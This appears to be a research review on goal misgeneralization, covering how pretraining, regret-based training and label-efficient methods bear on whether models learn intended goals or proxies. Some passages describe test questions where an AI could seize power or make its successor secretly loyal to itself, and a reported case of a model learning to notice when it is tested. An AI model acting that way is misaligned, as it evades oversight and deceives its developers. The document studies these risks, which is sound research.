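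If the error variance for the coin is four times that for position, position gets 80% of the weight. If pretraining makes the variances equal, each gets half, and if it reduces the coin's variance to a quarter of position's, the coin gets 80%. An agent that can barely see coins therefore has a reason to rely on position, which better vision of coins removes. But pretraining that reduces both variances by the same factor leaves the weights unchanged, and if the agent perceives both perfectly, every mixture of the two fits again. Good recognition makes the intended goal easier to learn, but it doesn't give the agent evidence that this goal is the intended one.

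Recognition may also become less robust as developers train a model towards a goal. Fang and colleagues cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness fell almost continuously as they fine-tuned pretrained image models. A pretrained model may be able to recognise coins in almost any setting, then lose some of that ability when trained on levels where the coin never moves.

The experiments on tool use bear more directly on goals, since they measure what an agent does, not just what it recognises. But they test whether agents complete unfamiliar tasks, so they don't show which goal an agent follows when two conflict. An agent could pass such tests through general competence while still pursuing a proxy for the intended goal.

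## Whether internet-scale pretraining separates goals from proxies

Developers first train large language models on text from much of the public internet. That text mentions coins in pockets, fountains and museums, so a model trained on it can easily tell a coin from the right-hand end of a game level. But even when varied text and images have taught a model to tell two concepts apart, later training may not choose the one the developers intended, so pretraining alone does not solve the problem of proxies.

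Suppose a company wants polite replies to its customers and fine-tunes a pretrained model on 5,000 examples. Every reply it approves is polite and long, and every reply it rejects is rude and short. The model can already tell politeness from length, but "write politely" and "write at length" fit all 5,000 examples equally well, so fine-tuning does not change an ideal learner's odds between the two rules. Pretraining can decide the outcome, but only by making one rule more probable than the other. If it left odds of 4 to 1 in favour of length, the learner gives politeness a probability of 20% after fine-tuning. If it left odds of 9 to 1 in favour of politeness, that probability is 90%.

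### Grammar and surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured knowledge and preference separately in RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT. They pretrained 12 versions on 1 million to 1 billion words from Wikipedia and online books. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

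To find out whether a model could represent a feature, they fine-tuned the model on sentences where that feature alone determined the label. Most models did almost perfectly, even on test sentences built from new templates. Only two grammatical features caused trouble, and only for models pretrained on less than 100 million words.

To find out which feature a model preferred, they fine-tuned it on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while every sentence labeled 0 had neither. They then tested the model on sentences that had only one of the two features.

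The models pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface cue, although nearly all could represent the grammatical one. RoBERTa base leaned towards grammar. It usually ignored the word "the", even though the word's presence matched the label in every fine-tuning example. But it still followed surface cues much of the time, and the models generally had a strong preference for cues based on capital letters.

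Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples with examples that fit the grammatical rule but not the other rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Distinguishing examples needed before grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100, if any number was enough |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa base) | already partly winning with none |

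These are averages over very different tasks. In a typical task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with capital letters, RoBERTa base needed at most 10 distinguishing examples to follow grammar reliably. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed more than 30, and did so reliably only when given 100. The ideal learner needs distinguishing examples in proportion to its initial bias in bits. If each example carried the same evidence for every model, the extra pretraining cut that bias by more than two thirds.

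This is good evidence for the second claim, at least for simple features of sentences. It doesn't contradict the argument about perfectly correlated proxies, because ordinary text has many sentences where grammar and surface cues don't coincide, and tracking the grammar helps a model predict missing words. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because RoBERTa base also trained on news and other web text that the 12 smaller runs lacked, and Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets.

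They expect learning preferences about more abstract features to take more data. Judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, depends on grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world.

### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied that task. In MultiNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first, so a model can score well by counting shared words. The HANS test set contains pairs where counting shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but doesn't imply it.

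They ran a similar test in which the task is to tell whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order, such as whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random starting weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
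| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

More parameters and more pretraining text both helped a good deal on HANS. Neither made much difference on PAWS, where every model did worse than random guessing.

Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to the fine-tuning data. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs (an α of about 0.2%), the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. They removed pairs that broke the pattern, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and once the removals reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy.

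So the pretrained models relied on a few hundred counterexamples to learn that shared words are a poor guide. The network without pretraining could not use those examples. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. This fits the suggestion that larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds because they had less to memorize.

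Quora's data contain counterexamples too, 247 in 364,000, but the intended rule is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. The number of distinguishing cases a model needs therefore depends both on how easily it can represent the intended rule and on how strongly it prefers the proxy.

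Where the counterexamples did reduce BERT's reliance on shared words, they did so slowly. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Developers who stopped training when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would have had a model that relied more on shared words than one trained for longer.

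This result is compatible with RoBERTa base's preference for grammar without any counterexamples, because the two experiments used rules of very different difficulty. Pretraining can apparently lead a model to choose a rule about "-ing" verbs over one about the word "the", yet leave it dependent on counterexamples when the intended rule concerns what a sentence implies. These are small, old models, and current ones would surely do better on HANS. But greater size and further pretraining have not eliminated accidental rules. The 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 still learned all three accidental patterns that Murray and colleagues looked for in 2026.

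### Polar bears on grass

CLIP, an image model trained on web data, copes well with many of the distribution shifts that trouble ImageNet models, largely because its training data is more varied. But researchers had designed the tests of this robustness around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test around CLIP's weaknesses in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*.

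The CounterAnimal dataset contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with backgrounds labelled by hand. The photographs come from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. The dataset includes only animals for which one particular CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between its best and worst backgrounds. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

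Other CLIP models also did worse on the unusual backgrounds. The last column of this table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the factor by which the odds of a right answer fall.

| CLIP network | Training images | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop (points) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smallest here) | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
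| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, selected for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |

Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by less than two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger web collection can contain the same biases as a smaller one. A smaller but more carefully selected collection did much better. Larger networks also had smaller drops, and they conclude that a larger network makes CLIP more robust.

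That conclusion looks weaker when the effect is measured in odds. Better models have smaller drops partly because they make fewer mistakes of every kind. Moving an animal to an unusual background more than halves the odds of a right answer for every model in the table, and the largest network is only slightly less affected than the smallest. A larger network trained on the same images is still better at recognising animals on unusual backgrounds.

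These changes of background reduced the performance of ImageNet models less than that of CLIP. This doesn't show that ImageNet models are more robust in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs by looking for CLIP's failures. Photographs chosen by looking for an ImageNet model's failures would probably have favoured CLIP.

Some of the drop may have causes other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* examined which parts of CounterAnimal's images influence CLIP's answers. CLIP got 32.1% of the photographs with usual backgrounds wrong and 46.6% of those with unusual ones, but errors driven mainly by the background made up about the same proportion in both sets, 6.23% and 7.26%. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

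This is a fair warning against blaming every lost point on the background, but it may understate the background's role. A network can base its answer mostly on the animal and still need the background to tell two similar species apart. The paper's own experiment suggests this. It used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, and accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. Accuracy barely changed for a few classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images could explain some of the loss.

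CLIP also relied on backgrounds in other tests. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million images instead of 400 million, was less sensitive to the background. However, *From What to How* (2025) finds that larger CLIP models are consistently better at telling real members of a class from misleading images.

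*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) provides the clearest sign that CLIP can pass the first test and fail the second. It concludes that CLIP has learned both the features that identify an object and the misleading ones, but often uses the misleading ones. When asked to tell spiders from crabs, CLIP correctly identified only 42% of the spiders photographed on a beach, which is worse than guessing.

### When the data never record the cause

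In the example of drownings and ice-cream sales, the model could find the temperature in its data. A more pessimistic argument about pretraining concerns causes that the data leave out. Suppose that on sunny days, 90% of people in shorts buy an ice cream, and on other days 25% of them do. The data record shorts and ice cream but not the weather. The best prediction for someone in shorts is then

$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts})=0.90\,s+0.25\,(1-s),$$

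where s is the share of sunny days among the days when people wear shorts. In a town where s is 80%, the answer is 77%. In a town where s is 20%, it is 38%.

A model trained on equal numbers of records from both towns will predict 57.5%, which is 19.5 points too low in one town and 19.5 points too high in the other. Another billion records in the same proportions would not change the prediction. Adding a third town would only change the average. To get the right answer for a particular town, developers need training data with that town's mix of weather, or a label on each record identifying the town.

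This limit on what variety can do applies only if nothing else in a record indicates the weather. Suppose records mention sunscreen on 60% of sunny days and 5% of other days, whether or not anyone buys an ice cream. With the two towns mixed equally, a record that mentions both shorts and sunscreen has about a 92% chance of coming from a sunny day, and the prediction rises to 85%. If the record mentions shorts but not sunscreen, the prediction falls to 44%. Web text is full of such clues about who wrote it, where and when, and a neural network can combine them to estimate something that no document states.

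Proponents reply that a model trained on a fixed collection can form hypotheses about hidden causes but can never confirm which is right without labels or experiments. That seems too strong as a claim about prediction, because a model that guesses the weather well will predict the rest of the text better than one that guesses badly. The reply is stronger when several hypotheses fit the text equally well, since the data then can't identify the right one.

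Acting is harder than predicting, because something can predict an outcome without causing it. In one hypothetical town, half the days are sunny. People there wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days, and they buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, whatever they are wearing. Shorts are therefore a good predictor of ice-cream purchases, since 77% of people in shorts buy ice cream and only 38% of the rest do. But if an ice-cream seller gave everyone free shorts to wear, an average of 57.5% of people would still buy ice cream, the same as before.

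A model that only has to predict sales loses nothing by relying on shorts, but an agent that has to raise sales would waste effort on them. The argument therefore matters most for systems that learn from fixed text and then act, because their actions create situations the text doesn't cover. Further training in a new place won't necessarily help. If all the new data come from watching people in a cloudy town, the model will learn to predict 38% there without learning how giving away shorts would affect sales.

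### Learning about causes by reading

One reply is that much pretraining text explains what causes what, in casual writing as well as scientific papers. This text includes general principles, such as that correlation isn't causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes the tides. A model trained on it could use both to predict the effects of its actions when it starts to act, and further training on those actions could then correct its mistakes. Most people also learned science from books instead of their own experiments.

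Those who think pretraining leaves models confused about causes accept part of this reply. They agree that a model will learn to imitate conversations about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. But they doubt that the reasoning will be robust, and doubt even more that a model will use what it has read about causes when it makes other predictions. They also point out that people learn with the help of intuitive theories of cause and effect, not from books alone.

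The dispute then moved to mathematics. Supporters of the reply pointed out that GPT-3 could do well on word problems without fine-tuning for them. Their opponents answered that doing well on a certain range of problems is different from doing mathematics robustly, and that the model's mistakes are unlike people's. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the exchange is no longer a good reason to doubt what they can learn from text. But mathematical skill doesn't show whether a model applies a causal fact from one document when it chooses an action somewhere else.

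Later work on that narrower question is encouraging but mixed. According to the survey of earlier research in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), developers can give a model new beliefs by training it on artificial documents that assert them, but the model may learn them imperfectly, for instance when the documents contain negations. Warnings about causes are often negations, such as "Shorts don't make people buy ice cream."

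### Whether the internet explains "follow instructions"

In a similar disagreement about goals, one side argues that the internet contains more than enough information to specify the idea of following instructions within ethical limits. On this view, if a model has trained on nearly all of the internet, is capable enough to transform the economy, and has been told to follow instructions ethically, it would be very strange for it not to understand what its developers want. It might occasionally misread an instruction, but it should understand the general aim before reinforcement learning gives it any strong goals of its own.

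Those who doubt that pretraining separates goals from proxies point to the strange concepts that models learn. GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web pages, yet when researchers searched for the inputs that would make it most likely to produce a particular word, such as "girl" or "evil", they found strings of nonsense. If a model's concept of "evil" is this strange at the extremes, its concept of the most ethical possible action might be too.

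The first side replies that strange responses to carefully designed gibberish are a failure of skill and are no evidence that the model is pursuing some other goal. That seems right for GPT-2, since nobody had trained it to pursue "girl" or "evil". The example matters more for a system that searches hard for actions that score well by its own concept of ethics, because the search could find cases where that concept is wrong. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, so the example is weak evidence about how well a modern model represents ethics.

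Most of this dispute is about whether the model understands what its developers want. Suppose the optimists are right that it does. It also understands flattery, obedience to whoever is watching, and how a cautious company would like its product to sound, because internet text covers those too. If the fine-tuning examples fit both "follow instructions ethically" and "say what a cautious company would approve of", understanding the difference doesn't determine which one the model will act on. The optimists must also assume that training will connect behaviour to the concept named in the instructions. Naming a concept had a large effect in experiments by Si and colleagues, but they changed only the prompt, not the weights.

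On a more mixed view, human writing contains the structure of moral reasoning as well as its conclusions. A model trained on far more of it would therefore reason better about ethics and need only a little further training to bring out a serious and decent character. The danger, on this view, is the growing amount of reinforcement learning, which pulls a model towards whatever developers can easily score in bulk. If so, more pretraining and more reinforcement learning have opposite effects on a model's goals, and calling both "scale" hides the difference.

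### Changing what the text says about AI

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, including many fictional ones that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI.

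One model was pretrained on ordinary web text. Another was pretrained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were pretrained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one set of these documents and badly in the other.

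The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would help an AI gain power or protect itself. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the questions based on textbooks.

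| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues see the effect of the added documents as self-fulfilling, because a model learns how AI systems are supposed to behave and then behaves that way. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the effect didn't depend on having documents about the same situations. The evidence that negative stories cause harm is weaker. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% could come from models with no strong leaning. The documents about bad behaviour also made no difference to scores on the textbook questions.

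The results after post-training matter more for the second claim. All four models received the same supervised fine-tuning and the same training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI. The difference in pretraining therefore still had a large effect after identical fine-tuning.

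The preference from pretraining largely survived because the fine-tuning data had little bearing on the choices in the test. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, and seldom covered deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Unexpectedly, the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI became slightly worse after fine-tuning, and the model pretrained with documents about bad behaviour ended up better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

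The quantity of text mattered much less than its content. Adding 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of pretraining brought the rate of misaligned choices after fine-tuning to 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from ten times as many tokens spread throughout pretraining. Hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary web text had not had that effect. The useful documents often showed an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, which makes them close to written examples of cases that distinguish the goal from its proxies.

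It is uncertain whether this would work for a frontier system. The questions were short, the acceptable option was plainly visible, and the models were too weak to be tested on carrying out a plan. Tice and colleagues used one random seed per model and no reinforcement learning. The documents about well-behaved AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models were later fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour.

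Several groups have since tried similar documents in *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* surveys their results and describes them as mixed. In one study, documents about a model's constitution (a written statement of how it should behave) improved its behaviour on new tasks, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, documents about the developers' specification changed what a model learned from later fine-tuning, which is the effect the second claim needs. But in a third study, the benefits tended to disappear when developers then trained the model to reason, and the documents brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations or tasks. A fourth found weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure.

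## Data that tells the goals apart

New data separates two goals if it contains cases where they lead to different behaviour and the feedback in those cases favours the intended goal. Under good conditions, very little such data is enough.

Suppose developers want an agent to collect a certain object, and there are ten features that might or might not be part of the goal, such as being yellow, being round, or being at the right-hand end of the level. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate goals. If the object has had all ten features in every training level, all 1,024 goals fit, and a billion more levels of the same kind would leave all 1,024. Now the developers build a level where the object has every feature except yellow. If collecting it earns the reward, every goal that requires yellow is wrong, and half of the candidates remain. After k levels of this kind the number left is

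$$\frac{1024}{2^k},$$

so ten levels leave one goal.

This is the best case, because it assumes that every answer is right and that each level splits the candidates evenly. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. If each level excluded just one wrong goal, the developers would need 1,023 levels. Neural networks also learn less from each case than this ideal learner does, since agents in the dish maze still pursued the proxy after roughly 400 distinguishing levels. Even so, the developers only had to list ten features rather than 1,024 goals.

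### Choosing levels by regret

Sometimes a game's level generator can produce levels that distinguish the goals but rarely does. Developers could then look for levels where the agent does badly and train on those more often. Low reward doesn't reliably identify such levels, because every agent gets zero reward in a maze where the cheese is walled off. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels with the lowest reward, and the resulting agents were not competent in any levels.

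A better measure is *regret*, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own result:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In the cheese mazes, each step of delay reduces the value of the cheese by 0.1%, so cheese 21 steps away is worth 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner and never reaches this cheese has a regret of 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner and the agent takes the shortest path there, its regret is zero. Its regret is also zero if the cheese is walled off, because no agent could have done better.

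*Minimax expected regret* is the aim of minimizing regret on whichever mixture of levels makes it largest, as if an adversary studied the agent and then picked the levels. By Theorem 2 of the same paper, a policy within ε of the best possible score on this measure has an average return after deployment within ε of the best possible, whatever the value of α.

A policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret anywhere, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after deployment. With ε at 2%, the loss after deployment is at most 0.02, whereas Theorem 1 allowed a loss of more than 0.45 under ordinary training with the same tolerance.

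The guarantee depends on an adversary that can choose any level the agent might meet after deployment and a reward that is correct in all of them. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion. It also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level, because there may then be no policy that avoids regret in every level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two algorithms that approximate this adversary. One, *robust prioritized level replay* (PLR⊥), keeps a store of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. In some rounds it draws new levels from the ordinary generator and estimates the agent's regret on them without training it. In other rounds it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. PLR⊥ can reuse a rare level many times, but only after the generator has produced it. A run of 200 million training steps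 draws roughly 3 million new levels, of which about 30 are distinguishing if α is 0.001%.

After each training round, ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also copies the levels it has just used, makes 12 random changes to each copy, and keeps the copies with high regret. The changes include adding or removing a wall and moving the mouse's starting position. One distinguishing level can therefore lead to many more.

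Both algorithms require the best possible return in each level. In one version of the experiments, a separate program calculated it exactly. This was easy for the cheese mazes, where the program only had to find the shortest path, but for keys and chests it had to compare 21,600 sequences of moves per level. In the other version, the algorithms used the best return the agent had achieved so far in that level.

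With exact values, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization in all three mazes at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. Ordinary training needed between 1% and 10%. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of both algorithms succeeded at 1%. Training took about twice as long as usual because the algorithms also had to run the agent in levels to estimate its regret.

Estimates of regret were less reliable. If an agent has never done well in a level, its best past return is low, so its estimated regret is low too, even if a better agent could do very well. This happened in the keys and chests game, where the levels that tell the goals apart have few chests. The agent rarely happened to open them quickly, so the adversary passed over the levels most needed for training. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this game, and its ability to edit levels seems to have added to the problem.

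The experiments where α was exactly zero matter most for perfectly correlated proxies. The outcome depended on what ACCEL's edits could change:

| Edits allowed | Distinguishing levels when α = 0 |
|---|---|
| Walls and starting positions, but not whether the cheese is in its usual place | none |
| Also moving the cheese, but only as often as the training generator does | none |
| Also moving the cheese anywhere | many, with exact or estimated regret |

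Only the last version could prevent goal misgeneralization at α = 0. Its edits widened the data by adding cases that the original generator never produced, and regret then directed training towards those cases. Without them, an agent that always goes to the corner has no regret for an adversary to find.

### Learning several rules and asking which one is meant

Developers may have plenty of unfamiliar cases but no feedback on them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such cases to learn several rules that fit the training data, then collects a few labels to choose between them. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could go by the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

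They train a single network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled photographs, and on the unlabelled ones, the answers of any two heads must be as close as possible to statistically independent. Requiring the heads to disagree would not be enough, because one head could reverse another's answers on the unlabelled photographs while both still classify by the animal. If those photographs show cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand, a head that classifies by the animal and a head that classifies by the background agree half the time, and neither head's answers help to predict the other's.

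The developers then label the photographs on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. With two heads, a single label was sometimes enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds where every bird in the labelled data had its usual background, which made the background a perfectly correlated proxy. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Choosing between two networks trained in the usual way gave only 36.0%, so a few labels were of little use when neither network had learned a good rule. With four labels, the method beat two kinds of fine-tuning that used 128. It also scored above 75% on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images pair a digit with a vehicle, where the standard methods did no better than guessing.

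The unlabelled photographs did include birds on unusual backgrounds. The network used these to learn how the rules differ, and the labels then showed which rule was intended. A developer with only ordinary CoinRun levels would have no examples on which the heads could disagree. Both heads may also miss the intended rule if many others fit. And the method isn't always the best choice. On the ordinary version of CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while an earlier method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels but only 40.6% without them.

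A person can also choose a head without new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head on MNIST-CIFAR. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose correctly from one training image. This feedback depends on how the network reaches its answer, not just on the answer, so the argument about perfectly correlated proxies doesn't rule it out.

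### Labels for where the data came from

In the example of the two towns, how well shorts predicted ice-cream sales depended on the local weather. If the records include the weather and the town's name, a learner can detect that the weather predicts sales in the same way in both towns and that shorts do not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) builds a training method on this idea. The method searches for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every environment, meaning every labelled source of data, such as a town.

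The number of environments this takes depends on the number of misleading features. Suppose a learner predicts whether ice cream will sell well on a given day, and both shorts and sunglasses are more common on days when it does. The table shows how much more common each is. Both features are measured in the same units and have equal random variation.

| Town | Increase in shorts | Increase in sunglasses | Increase in the sum |
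|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither feature is dependable across towns A and B, but their sum is, so a learner with data from only those towns could rely on the sum. Data from town C would show that it is misleading too.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this for a linear model. The method needs more environments than there are misleading features. Otherwise, its best solution uses misleading features and has a lower training error than the intended solution. They think complex data such as images will usually have far more misleading features than developers have environments.

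Without the linear assumption, having many training environments isn't enough to rule out a predictor that relies on misleading features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that ignores those features in nearly all the training data and uses them almost everywhere else. It looks nearly perfect by the method's practical measure, but gets almost every answer wrong if the misleading correlations reverse in a new environment. Training environments that roughly cover the whole range of possibilities would rule it out, but ordinary training should then do about as well as the method.

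The original paper reports more hopeful results, with two environments often enough in its experiments. It calls its theorem pessimistic because the number of environments required grows with the number of parameters in the learned representation. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes simple problems where two environments determine the right answer and a practical version of the method still fails to find it.

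None of this helps when a proxy is perfectly correlated with the intended goal in every environment. If developers sorted the original CoinRun levels into a hundred environments by scenery, the coin would still be at the right-hand end in all of them.

### Asking an expert

If developers can't produce distinguishing cases before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with the coin moved, then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent seemed unsure, the expert chose its next action.

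Each of five uncertainty measures, based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions, improved its results, even when it seldom asked for help. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It was rarely unsure when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, presumably because running right had always worked.

Trinh and colleagues next used a program that detects unusual inputs. It did better when it monitored the agent's internal activity than when it monitored the screen, where the coin takes up very few pixels. But asking at random moments worked about as well as monitoring internal activity, and clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

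To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than asking at random. The controller given the screen called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal activity called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

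They conclude that the agent probably had no internal representation of the coin. It had never needed one, and a system can't detect that an object is out of place if it doesn't represent that object. A pretrained model would probably recognise the coin, which removes this obstacle, but it might still see no reason to ask for help. The experiment also didn't use the expert's actions for further training, so the agent would have needed the same help on the next level.

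### Training on high-stakes decisions

For a language model, the most important cases for telling possible goals apart may be decisions that it seldom or never faces in ordinary training. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay from January 2026, proposes generating many such cases. In one, a user argues that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model encounters a strong argument that its real goal isn't the one in its instructions. In a third, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in a way that almost everyone would prefer.

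The essay recommends varying both the type of decision and irrelevant details such as setting and length. It compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five prongs may recognise one with four, but it is more likely to fail on forks with two or six, so developers should include those and decide in advance how to classify them. A small proportion of such cases might be enough, which would keep the cost low. Results from Tice and colleagues give this idea some support. They added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, but they tested the effect only on short written questions, not on decisions with consequences.

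The author has serious doubts about the proposal. If most of a model's training rewards one thing, and a few examples teach it to say its goal is something else, a model that reasons well may decide the examples were wrong. The author adds that nobody seems to know what it would mean for such a system to have a "true goal". The proposal also doesn't directly address models that develop their own objectives during training.

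A commenter raises a more immediate problem. As the commenter understands it, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in much this way, and the model became better at noticing when it was being tested. The author accepts this account, says the attempt seems to have mostly backfired, and calls this bad news for alignment in general.

If the account is right, the training introduced a new proxy. If a model can tell when a scenario is artificial, "behave well" and "behave well in tests" require the same action in every scenario the developers stage, so α is zero for the second goal no matter how many scenarios there are. The author suggests using more examples in more varied contexts, which would help only if some of them were hard to tell from real use.

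Another commenter asks where the right answers would come from. If developers had a process that could reliably find the right action in unfamiliar situations, they could use that process to make the decisions. The author replies that training a model on the process's answers would take fewer resources than running the process every time, and that a capable model might ignore a prompt more easily than its training. That explains why training would be useful, but developers would still have to find the right answers first.

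### Proxies nobody has thought of

Several of these methods don't require anyone to name the proxy, which weakens the main objection to all of them, that designers can't build cases against a proxy they haven't thought of. An adversary that maximizes regret needs the intended reward and a set of possible levels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* needs unlabelled cases on which the rules give different answers. In the example with ten features, the developers excluded 1,023 wrong goals without describing any of them.

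But someone still has to supply the variation. If there were three more features that the developers never thought to vary, 2³ = 8 goals would remain after all ten levels. ACCEL needed no description of the proxy "go to the corner", but it succeeded at α = 0 only because its designers had let edits move the cheese. So the objection still applies to features that nobody thinks to vary, or that nobody can vary before deployment. Listing what might change in a situation is usually easier than listing every wrong goal, but for a system that acts in the real world, even the first list will be incomplete.

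Capable models might help to extend it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding or creating rare situations with high regret. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried something similar with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. They gave it records of a mouse finding cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, and asked how the training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of their queries, the answer included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. This is encouraging, but the question was a strong hint, and this well-known example may have been in the model's training data.

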